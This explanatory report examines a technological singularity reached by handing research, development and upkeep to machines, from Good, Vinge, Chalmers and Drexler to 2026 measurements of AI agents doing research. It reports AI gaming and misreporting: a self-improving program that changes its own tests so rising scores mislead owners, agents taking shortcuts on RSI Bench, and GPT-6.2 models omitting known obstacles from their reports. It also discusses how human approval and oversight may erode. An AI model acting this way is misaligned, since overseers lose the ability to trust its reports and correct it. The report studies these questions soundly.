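# Delegating research, development and the upkeep of technology to machines as a route to a technological singularity

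## What does it mean to reach a singularity by delegation?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict or direct. In the best-known version, which goes back to a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good, a machine designs a smarter machine, which designs a still smarter one, and so on. In the delegation scenario, people hand research, development and the upkeep of technology to machines step by step, each time for an ordinary reason such as cost or convenience, until the technology advances beyond what its users can follow.

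Suppose a firm makes computer chips. Its engineers first give machines routine work such as sorting measurements, writing test programs and ordering parts. When that goes well, they let the machines choose which experiments to run and, some years later, design the chips. An engineer still approves each design, but she relies on its test results because the layout has become too intricate for her to follow. Then chips in use start to fail in ways that only the design system can diagnose, so the firm also gives it the repairs, the updates and the planning of spare parts. The engineers who knew the older methods retire, and nobody trains successors because no job requires the skill. If power companies, hospitals and farm suppliers have done the same, people will depend on technology that nobody alive could explain or repair.

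The feedback in this scenario runs through the whole process of research and production, without any machine rewriting itself or surpassing people at everything. Better chips supply more computing power, which lets the machines try more designs, some of which are for better chips.

Research here means finding out something that nobody knew, such as which material carries heat away fastest from a thin layer of silicon. Development turns the finding into a product that works reliably at an acceptable price. Upkeep means keeping existing technology running through repairs, updates, security fixes and replacement, and the amount of it grows as more is built. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) summarises a model of city growth by Bettencourt and colleagues in which Y = RX + EX′, where Y is the available resources, X is the existing infrastructure, R is the resources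 needed to maintain one unit of it, E is the resources needed to add one unit, and X′ is the rate of expansion. Resources used for upkeep are therefore unavailable for growth. If machines expanded the infrastructure but people still did the repairs, there would eventually be too few people to maintain it.

AI agents would do much of the desk work in the scenario. These are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and use tools such as a code editor. They depend on compute, the computing power developers use to train AI systems, run them and test ideas on them.

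### Several meanings of one word

The oldest sense of "singularity" is accelerating change. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his fellow mathematician, recalled a conversation about technical progress that kept speeding up and seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. This testimony is thin, because it is a one-sentence paraphrase that gives no date for the conversation, describes no mechanism and does not mention thinking machines.

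Superhuman minds are central to what Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer, meant by "singularity". He introduced the term in a 1983 opinion article, as Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* (2016). In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge made it a limit of prediction, a point "where our models must be discarded" because something smarter than people has begun to drive events. He listed four ways this could happen: computers could wake up, computer networks could wake up together with their users, people and machines could become very closely linked, or the brain could be improved biologically. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, and that without superhuman minds such progress would bring only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed.

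Delegation nevertheless recurs throughout Vinge's essay. He expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs as a sign that the singularity was approaching. He also thought the singularity might never happen if nobody managed to automate the design work behind better hardware, because performance would then level off and progress would end in a comfortable plateau. So on his account, machines take over design before a superhuman mind appears. He doubted that laws could stop this, since every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic edge over whoever abstains. He also considered upkeep, and thought the computer systems of 1993 would break under their own complexity if administrators could not draw on the collective knowledge of Usenet, the discussion network of the time.

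The third sense is mathematical. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, defines a technological singularity as a scenario in which self-accelerating advances cause infinite progress in finite time. He illustrates this with an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and the computers now do that work themselves. The first doubling takes two years. The computers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would take place within that time. Hutter does not believe in a literal infinity, because the laws of physics probably forbid it, but he thinks today's computers are so far from the physical limits that the acceleration would still look much like a true singularity. People would play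 a shrinking part in building the new computers, and before long they would only watch, without understanding, as matter changed form around them.

Mathematically, a small difference in one parameter can separate these senses. Let X be the stock of knowledge and let it grow as X′ = gX^φ, where g sets the pace and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential: X doubles at regular intervals and stays finite at every date. If φ is even slightly above 1, X reaches infinity at a definite date. For φ = 2 and a starting stock X₀, that date is 1/(gX₀). If φ is below 1, knowledge still grows, but each doubling takes longer than the last. According to Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, the most solid finding of such models is that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. He interprets the infinities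 as physicists interpret those in theories of gravity, as signs that the model no longer applies. A model can still fit the years before that point well.

Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, some of which contradict each other. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of accelerating change, tentatively ruled out growth fast enough to reach infinity because he found infinite information implausible. Theodore Modis defines the singularity as the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, when acceleration stops. D. J. LePoire fitted such a curve to the history of physics and found its midpoint in 1925, so physics may already have had its singularity in this sense. Delegation is closest to what Sandberg lists as self-improving technology, in which better technology allows faster development of still better technology, with no need for a superhuman mind. Sandberg also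 distinguishes a local singularity, in which one machine or small group pulls ahead, from a global one that involves the whole economy, and delegation belongs with the global kind.

The ambiguity has practical consequences now that executives describe the singularity as something already happening. *AI singularity explained* (Shivam) lists statements from mid-2026. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity, and in July both Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that we were in it. A year earlier, Altman had written more carefully of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then do the same. In October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lectured to economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, and he wrote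 in his newsletter, *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), that we are evidently in its early stages.

Clark's mechanism is close to the feedback in the chip story. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports his description of it: AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and the infrastructure supports more capable AI. In his extreme scenario, the American economy grows from 30.77 trillion dollars to roughly 44 trillion by 2030, which is a little over 9 percent a year, or one doubling in about eight years. That would be a startling acceleration for a rich country, but it is nothing like Hutter's singularity. Clark also expects each scientist to supervise hundreds or thousands of machine experts, not to lose track of the research, though he warned that machines may work at speeds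 that people struggle to supervise. He and Altman help run companies that sell this technology, which is another reason to ask which singularity they mean.

### Five conditions

The delegation scenario combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. The breakdown into five conditions below is original to this report.

1. Machines can do the research, including the parts that call for judgement, such as choosing what to study and noticing when a result is wrong.
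2. Their research speeds up further research. A machine that merely replaces a scientist at the same pace saves a salary and accelerates nothing.
3. Machines can also maintain and build what the research needs: laboratories, power stations, chip factories. Otherwise human hands set the pace.
4. The results outrun human understanding, so that even experts with time and help cannot explain why the technology works. They may still be able to check that it works.
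5. People cannot or will not take the work back, whether because the skills have gone, because rivals would pull ahead, or through the slide into dependence that Theodore Kaczynski and after him Bill Joy described.

Speed and understanding need separate entries because each has occurred without the other. The Industrial Revolution sped up economic growth and transformed daily life, but engineers could explain a steam engine or a power station part by part, and apprentices learned to mend them. Hutter cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that world output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and has doubled every fifteen years since industry arrived, sixty times as fast. Sandberg reports another of Hanson's fits, with an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, so the exact ratio depends on the method.

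A trained neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, is an example of how people can lose understanding of technology without its progress accelerating. As Erden explains in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025), it consists of thousands to billions of simple connected units whose numerical settings are adjusted little by little during training, and its internal structure makes no sense to a human reader. It would remain just as hard to read if all technical progress stopped tomorrow. Erden held that such networks could not drive a singularity at all, because they lose old knowledge when they learn something new. This fits badly with Clark's picture of AI working at the frontier of science, sometimes on its own, but the networks are opaque whether Erden or Clark is right about speed.

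Specialisation had already caused a milder loss of understanding, without machines. Ulam mentions that von Neumann, in one of his last articles, deplored that no one person could have more than a passing knowledge of a third of pure mathematics. Mathematicians as a group still covered the whole field. The delegation scenario requires a greater loss, in which people rely on some technology that no human specialist understands any more.

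The senses of "singularity" call on these conditions very unevenly.

| Sense | Machines do the research | Research speeds up research | Machines maintain and build | Understanding lost | No way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | yes | yes | only for it to last | no | no |
| Limit of prediction | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Infinite progress in finite time | yes | yes, faster than exponentially | yes | no | no |
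| Delegation scenario in full | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The entries apply to a singularity that comes about through delegation, since accelerating change as such has happened with human researchers alone. Infinite progress makes the heaviest demands on production. Among the models that Sandberg reviews, one by Ray Solomonoff from 1985 shows the loop in its purest form. Machines of nearly human skill join the computer scientists, the enlarged community improves computing power per dollar faster, and cheaper computing adds more machines to the community. Sandberg's worked cases start from a doubling time of four years and reach infinity after roughly five to twenty-two years, depending on how much money goes into AI. But the model contains no factories or repair crews. It assumes that money turns into working machines, and therefore that the condition about maintenance and building is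 already met.

The limit of prediction has a "no" under speed, even though Vinge himself expected a runaway, because machines could overtake people without accelerating. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover" in which human ability stays constant while machine ability starts far below it and rises at a steady rate until it passes the human level. People judge differences near their own level far better than differences below it, so the machines seem to stand still for years and then leap, although their rate of improvement hasn't changed. Hanson built an economic version, in which machines get cheaper until they replace human workers instead of assisting them. If computer prices fall at about their historical rate, his model economy goes from mostly human to mostly machine labour within a few years, even without assuming that faster economic growth speeds up technical progress.

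## How does it differ from a machine that improves itself?

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, often dated to 1965) argued in four steps that the first machine to outdo people at every intellectual task would set off an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in machine capability as machines design better machines.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
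2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Its products could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that people need never invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, which he expected before the year 2000.

The fourth step does not follow directly from the third, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher Chalmers fills this gap. If people designed the first machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design, so if it can design a machine better than that, it can design one better than itself. Good's definition is also stronger than the argument needs. He wanted a machine that outdoes people at everything, but the later steps use only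 its skill at designing machines, so it could be bad at law and poetry.

In his 2010 reconstruction, Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps an intelligent system from using its ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a legal ban. He thought a lack of will or active prevention was the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

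The step from AI to AI+ depends on how engineers reach human level. If they do it by machine learning, they can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. If they do it by copying a human brain into software neuron by neuron, improving the copy only makes it more faithful to the original, so they will need another method to go further.

The step from AI+ to AI++ rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds and the first machine is δ times as intelligent as its human designers, it can build a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself, and the nth machine in the line has at least δⁿ times human intelligence. With a gain of 10 percent per generation (δ = 1.1), the line passes a hundred times the human level by the 49th machine.

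Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. Returns might diminish, so that a 10 percent gain yields only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, for a total gain of about 21 percent however many generations follow. Intelligence might also have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. He regards diminishing returns as the most serious of these obstacles but thinks the thesis plausible, because small differences between people can lead to enormous differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, whose work led to the computer, whereas an average person's would have led to nothing important. The example is weaker than it looks, because Turing could draw on the work of generations of logicians, and we can't infer from one person's advantage over another how much a better designer gains once the easy improvements are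 gone.

Chalmers then shows that the argument works without any general notion of intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers create still better programmers. Gains in that ability must also bring gains in other abilities that people care about, such as science. This version is much closer to delegation, in which employers automate particular skills.

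### One project or many

Chalmers notes that a system far below people in overall ability could start the loop, provided that it could improve itself or design better successors. Eliezer Yudkowsky called such a program a "seed AI". Its designers write a first version that can work on its own code, and each improved version continues the work. The code that does the rewriting can itself be rewritten, so one improvement can make the next easier to find. Chalmers mentions a theoretical example, Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine" of 2003, which changes its own code once it has proved that the change is worthwhile. When Chalmers wrote, nobody had built one, and he saw large practical obstacles to reaching AI that way.

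Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the prospect on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and again on stage in June 2011, as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records. "Foom" was their word for the sudden take-off. In a summary quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky predicted "a fast, local increase in capability", where "fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The resulting system would be far smarter than anything else around and could quickly make advances that would take people decades.

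According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something more like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people invent and improve many technologies. Each technology becomes a starting point for others, as mechanical gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway, and no single workshop could have developed that whole sequence alone.

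Yudkowsky predicts that progress will be both fast and concentrated in one place, but one could accept either claim without the other. In Hanson's economic model, machines largely displace human labour within a few years, but the change is spread across the economy. Whether progress is concentrated depends largely on whether rivals can use the leader's improvements. A change that fits only one program's peculiar code doesn't help them. But they can buy a general method, copy it or work it out for themselves, which shrinks the leader's advantage.

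Chalmers adds that if the first AI+ greatly valued creating still more intelligent machines, nothing might stop it. If an AI+ with that goal arrived later, other machines of similar ability could hold it back. Delegation is a global process, so it fits Hanson's view of where improvement would happen, but it leaves open how fast.

### Research as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019), then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes AI progress without a self-improving machine. He starts with research and development, which produces AI systems and consists of many loosely connected tasks, none of which requires competence at everything. These tasks include inventing training algorithms, building tests, searching for better network designs, designing chips, checking products and dealing with customers.

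Drexler argues that if AI can eventually do any human task, it can do each of the tasks involved in AI research and development. Some of the products of AI research are tools for AI research, so the technology improves recursively even though no system in the process modifies itself. In his slides for a January 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), he describes research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate".

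Drexler expects this to lead to "comprehensive AI services", a very large set of systems that each do a particular job for a client. One of the jobs is developing new services, and this takes over the role that other writers give to a single machine with general intelligence. If a hospital needs a system to plan operations and none exists, it can order one from the development services, without needing a machine that already knows how to do everything.

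Drexler separates learning from competence. The two go together in people, but software developers routinely keep them apart. A translation program can be fixed when its makers release it, and it need not contain the machinery that trained it. This separation is useful for self-driving cars. A developer can collect the experience of a whole fleet, perhaps millions of miles a day, train an improved system centrally, test it and send it to every car. A car that rewrote itself would learn only from its own journeys, and nobody would have tested the new version before the car used it on the road.

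Drexler also argues that by the time a program could rewrite itself into something much better, it would already be very good at developing AI. Its owners could use that skill in their ordinary research, where they can replace, compare and test the parts separately. Packing the whole process into one autonomous agent would be harder and gain them nothing. He therefore thinks that automating research is the direct path to an intelligence explosion, and that waiting for a self-transforming agent has made people complacent about it.

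The conclusion depends on the hypothesis that AI will come to automate and speed up all human tasks. Drexler himself expected fundamental innovations, and the choice of what to search for, to depend on human insight "for some time to come". If AI speeds up most of the tasks but the rest remain slow, the whole process speeds up by less.

A different objection is that agents with broad abilities and goals of their own will outcompete a collection of services. Such an agent could pursue a large aim without waiting for instructions, so a company or army that used one might get ahead of a cautious rival. Chalmers raised a related doubt in 2010. He thought systems without goals would be limited, and so would any intelligence explosion that involved them. He also thought the arrangement would be unstable, because somebody would eventually build machines with capacities like ours.

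Drexler replies that buyers want the car driven, the theorem proved or the opponent disarmed, and services can deliver all of that. These services can even include agents, as long as each is a stable product with a bounded task. He concedes that armies and firms may give machines control of quick tactical decisions, where reaction time counts. He sees much less incentive to do so for strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice they get. He thinks someone will probably build the other kind of agent unless actively prevented, since advanced services would make it easier and many people want to do it. He hopes that by then the world will have equally capable services to defend itself with.

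The reply works well against the claim that general agents are necessary, but less well against the claim that competition will favour them. A task that is bounded on paper can be very open in practice. An AI agent told to make the next model cheaper to train, and left alone for a week, has to make plans, choose intermediate goals and decide how to use its compute. Drexler admits that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. His point about strategy also assumes that people can still judge the advice. In the full delegation scenario they gradually lose that ability, and their final decision may then become a formality.

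### Three loops

Drexler's account covers all research and development, but some parts of that work feed back much faster than others. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops by what the machines improve.

In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms, the training data and the adjustments that developers make after the main training. This produces better AI, which improves the software further. In the chip technology loop, AI also takes on the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Better chips let the same number of factories supply more computing power for the next generation of AI. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run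 the factories, so the number of chips grows as well as their quality.

Forethought expects machines to take over software research first, then chip research, then chip production. AI companies can generate the data they need to automate their own software research, and all of the work happens on computers. Chip research depends on specialists at other companies who pass their knowledge from master to apprentice, and its experiments require physical equipment. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

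Earlier loops keep running when later ones start, so Forethought identifies three possible explosions. It measures them in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it. A program that needs half the computing power for the same result counts as a doubling of effective compute. Progress accelerates if doubling the loop's input more than doubles its output.

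| Type of explosion | Work that machines take over | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | about three months to train a model | about 50% | 10¹² times |
| AI-technology | AI and chip research | many months to refit factories and print chips | about 75% | 10¹⁸ times |
| Full-stack | AI and chip research, plus mining, building and running chip factories | years to build a factory | about 90% | 10²³ times, using energy available on Earth |

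Forethought calls the figures very rough, and the percentages leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. Effective compute had recently been growing about tenfold a year, so the software row corresponds to about twelve years of progress at that pace, which might happen in much less time. The quickest loop is also the least likely to accelerate and would reach its limits first.

A software explosion might therefore start within months and then fade, after which further progress would depend on chips and factories. Forethought finds three courses fairly plausible: this "bumpy" one; a gradual one, in which software progress never accelerates by itself; and a rapid one, in which a large software explosion shortens the delays in chip research and construction before the explosion fades.

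The loops also bear on the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Forethought thinks that a software explosion would most likely happen in the United States, and that one company might get far ahead, because whoever already had the chips and the best algorithms could continue alone. Improving chip technology would involve suppliers in countries such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would need mines, power stations and builders in many countries, and might favour places that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. Yudkowsky's local take-off is therefore most plausible if most of the progress comes from software, and Hanson's broad one if progress has to wait for factories.

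### One improvement, followed through both

The practical difference is easiest to see in a single discovery, such as a training method that would produce an equally capable model with half the compute.

A seed AI examines its own training code, writes a change and tests it on a small copy of itself. The copy does well, so the AI trains a full-sized successor and gives it control of the computers. The successor can do twice as many training runs on the same computers, and it uses those runs to look for the next change.

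The owners have most of their influence before the program starts changing itself, when they can choose the goal, write the tests and limit the compute. Later they can cut the power or, if they kept a copy, restore an older version, but first they have to notice that something is wrong. That may be hard if the program can also change its tests, because a rising score could then mean a better program or an easier test. The owners could insist on approving each new version, but only if they had built the program so that it cannot install changes by itself.

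In a laboratory staffed by AI agents, several agents contribute to each discovery. One reads the results of past experiments and proposes a new method. Another writes the code, and others train small models with and without the new method. A checking agent looks for mistakes, such as test questions in the training data. The laboratory then does a full training run, which takes about three months, and separate systems evaluate the finished model before it takes over the agents' jobs.

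People could step in at each of these points. They could reject the proposal, read the records of the small experiments, order an independent replication or refuse the compute for the full run. They could also sell the new model to customers while still using the old one for research. Because the method is separate from any system that uses it, they could publish it, keep it secret or abandon it without having to reverse changes to an existing system.

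Drexler distinguishes three ways for people to stay involved. Participation means doing part of the work themselves, guidance means setting goals and assessing results, and monitoring means watching, ready to intervene if something goes wrong. He argues that only participation has to slow research, so fast research and human oversight are compatible.

People can watch the work without delaying it, but a laboratory that needs their approval has to wait. If a person takes one day to approve a change, the delay adds about 1 percent to a three-month training cycle. Forethought estimates that developers could implement and test some post-training improvements in a day. The same approval would double the length of that cycle, so the temptation to skip it is strongest when progress is fastest.

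Having many agents check one another may also provide less protection than it appears to. Drexler's case for safety relies on diverse, independent systems that test and criticise each other's work. It would be simpler for a laboratory to give every job to copies of its best model, but the copy that checked the training method might miss the same flaw as the copy that proposed it.

If the laboratory removes every human approval and uses one model throughout, it differs little from a seed AI. The organisation as a whole then uses computing power to produce better versions of itself. An outsider could reasonably call it a machine that improves itself, even though no single program in it does. Keeping the work in separate steps allows people to intervene, but only if someone has the authority and the time to do so.

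### Where automated AI research fits

AI research is one of many kinds of work that people could delegate. It is the strongest candidate for a fast feedback loop, because most of it takes place on computers and it produces the systems that do the next round of research. But people could delegate a great deal without delegating AI research. For example, a country could stop improving AI and spend the next forty years handing its power grid, farms and drug research to the systems it already had. Nothing in this process would speed up by itself, but by the end there might be nobody left who could run the grid by hand.

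Conversely, recursive self-improvement could happen with very little of the wider handover. An AI company could automate all its research and improve its models very quickly while people elsewhere went on designing bridges and repairing pumps. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique of singularity forecasts, says that anyone making such a forecast has to name a quantity, assert that its growth will accelerate, and predict a break in human history as a result. That quantity is the intelligence of machines in Good's argument but technology as a whole in the delegation scenario, and technology can grow for reasons other than gains in machine intelligence.

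MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an intermediate case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that once AI can meaningfully stand in for human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress could happen in a decade, even with no software feedback loop, no further growth in compute and slower gains in algorithmic efficiency. The acceleration would come from a huge addition to the research workforce. If they are right, a failure of Chalmers's proportionality thesis would rule out Good's explosion but not very rapid change.

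A fast loop in AI research would still make it much more likely that machines take over the rest of research, development and upkeep, since each better model could do jobs that the last one couldn't. This depends on the improved abilities being useful outside AI research. Models might get steadily better at training models but hardly any better at chemistry or repairing turbines. Chalmers treats the strength of this connection as an open question, but he points out that it can be indirect, since a machine that excels at designing AI but is poor at chemistry could design another machine that is good at it.

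## How much research do machines already do?

The delegation scenario depends first on what AI systems can contribute to research now. The most detailed records come from AI companies, which use AI agents to develop the next generation of AI and have begun to publish counts of what the agents do. Outside groups have also given agents research problems and scored the results.

Research takes several skills. Suppose an engineer wonders why a language model keeps failing at long division. She suspects it would learn better if it saw easy problems before hard ones, so she trains two small models, one on problems sorted from easy to hard and one on the same problems shuffled. The first does better. She checks that the difference isn't due to chance or a bug, then writes to her colleagues, who decide whether to try the method on a full-sized model. She has chosen a question, formed a hypothesis,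 designed and run an experiment, judged the result and written it up. By late 2026, agents at the leading AI companies did much of the experimental work. People still chose most of the questions and supplied most of the important ideas, and they had to check the agents' conclusions closely.

### OpenAI's count of finished tasks

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The term refers to a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents finish a task unaided. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent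 in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

The tasks come from the everyday work of OpenAI's staff. For the September report, an AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The technology writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that OpenAI revised the method for November. Unlike the November figures, the September figures count tasks in which the agent succeeded with human help. Someone had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

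OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so many of these "research tasks" are ordinary software engineering. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). This could distort the trend in either direction. The success rate can rise without any change in the model if researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it. It can also stay flat while the model improves, because researchers may trust a better model with messier problems.

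The usefulness of a 46 percent success rate depends on how long the results take to check. Suppose a researcher hands over ten three-hour tasks, and a failed attempt leaves her with nothing usable. At October's rate, the agents save her 13.8 hours of work, but she still has to find out which attempts succeeded. If each check takes an hour, she comes out 3.8 hours ahead. If each takes an hour and a half, it would have been faster to do everything herself. At March's rate, she would have lost time if each check took more than about 41 minutes.

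Agents must succeed far more often before people would barely need to check their work. Naam calculates that they succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Some of the figures below come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT.

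| Kind of work at OpenAI | Estimated success rate of agents |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments in which models train or take tests | 29% |
| Writing code for inference, which means running a finished model | 25% |

One likely reason for the spread is that some jobs depend more than others on the rest of the company's systems. An agent that monitors a training run watches a set of measurements and raises an alert when one looks abnormal. New inference code has to work with many other people's software and stay fast and correct when a very large number of users send requests at once. The monitoring tasks may also be shorter.

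### Questions and ideas

There is little sign that agents choose what OpenAI studies. For the September report, the company sorted the agents' output using a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scheme divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them, and communicating the findings. In January, agents mostly wrote code. By August, they also did far more technical troubleshooting and monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output.

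OpenAI measured this in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. The number of tokens is a poor measure of importance, since a research director can cancel a project in one sentence while the code for a single experiment may run to thousands of lines. OpenAI's description of who makes the decisions is more informative. According to the company, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

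The company also asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models came from. Researchers who work on pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some of them said they developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training, which adjusts a model after the main phase, and in safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

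These are recollections, and people tend to remember their own part in a conversation best. The second pre-training researcher's story also shows that credit is hard to divide. If an idea and a suggestion work only in combination, there is no correct percentage of credit for either contributor.

OpenAI's staff still thought they were better than agents at judging which research directions were promising, a skill they call research taste. One of them said he had no confidence that the human lead in ideas would last much longer.

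### Experiments

AI agents have made the clearest progress at running experiments that someone else has designed. CORE-Bench tests this skill by giving an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asking it to rerun everything and check whether it gets the same results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a success rate of about 20 percent in 2024. Fifteen months later, agents did so well that the test could no longer measure improvement. Reproducing a paper takes care and technical skill, but the original researchers have already supplied the question, the hypothesis and the method.

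Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* (2026) compares 18 AI models on a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as efficiently as possible. The agents worked on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's internal settings during training. Prime Intellect scored each one by how much of the gap between the starting method and the human record it closed. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7 percent in 8.7 days of work. It had closed only about 41 percent after the first 24 hours, by calculation from the listed scores, so about half of its progress came later. The next best model closed 53.6 percent, and none matched the record.

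The contest has one clear goal and a score that the agent can check after every attempt. A broader test gives agents less guidance. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks that about 60 AI researchers contributed to Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. The tasks range from choosing training data to designing a model's structure. In each task, the agent receives a working method with its code and data, and tries to improve on it within a fixed time limit of at most twelve hours on one high-end AI chip. It can check its progress against a practice test as often as it likes. The final score, taken from a hidden test, is the share of the gap between the original method and a theoretical best that the agent has closed. On one task the original method solves 11 percent of problems, so an agent that reaches 74 percent has closed 71 percent of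 the gap.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best of 13 models, with an average of 29.7 percent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 24.9 percent. The theoretical best may be out of anyone's reach, so 29.7 percent does not mean that the model is three tenths as good as a human researcher. Agents made real progress on infrastructure and post-training but hardly any on pre-training, where no model averaged more than 6.2 percent. An improvement in pre-training would benefit everything that comes after it.

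The weak pre-training scores seem at odds with OpenAI researchers' reports that Codex contributed pre-training ideas. This may be because the researchers could discard bad suggestions, whereas an agent working alone had to recognise them itself. Yi and Gosai report that agents stopped too early, tested the wrong ideas and took shortcuts, all failures that an experienced colleague might have caught. They conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. Epoch AI's Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reaches the same conclusion from early evidence on another test, InnovationEval.

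### Judging and reporting the result

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), an independent study, examined how well agents draw conclusions from experiments they have run. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, then a recent Anthropic model, were given two research questions from papers that human researchers had written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not recall the answers from training data. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

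Two questions are a small sample, and stronger models have appeared since. The judges may have been hard to please because they had spent a long time answering the same questions themselves, but that work also made them better able than almost anyone to notice a plausible mistake. Their verdict fits what OpenAI's staff say about newer models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), agents still struggle with research judgement and experiment planning, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

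Machines are better at writing up research than at some other research tasks. Between August and October, OpenAI's agents had an estimated success rate of 69 percent on communication tasks, compared with 58 percent on analysis and 43 percent on building research infrastructure. However, a fluent report can be misleading. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its November models, includes tests of whether the models conceal obstacles. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

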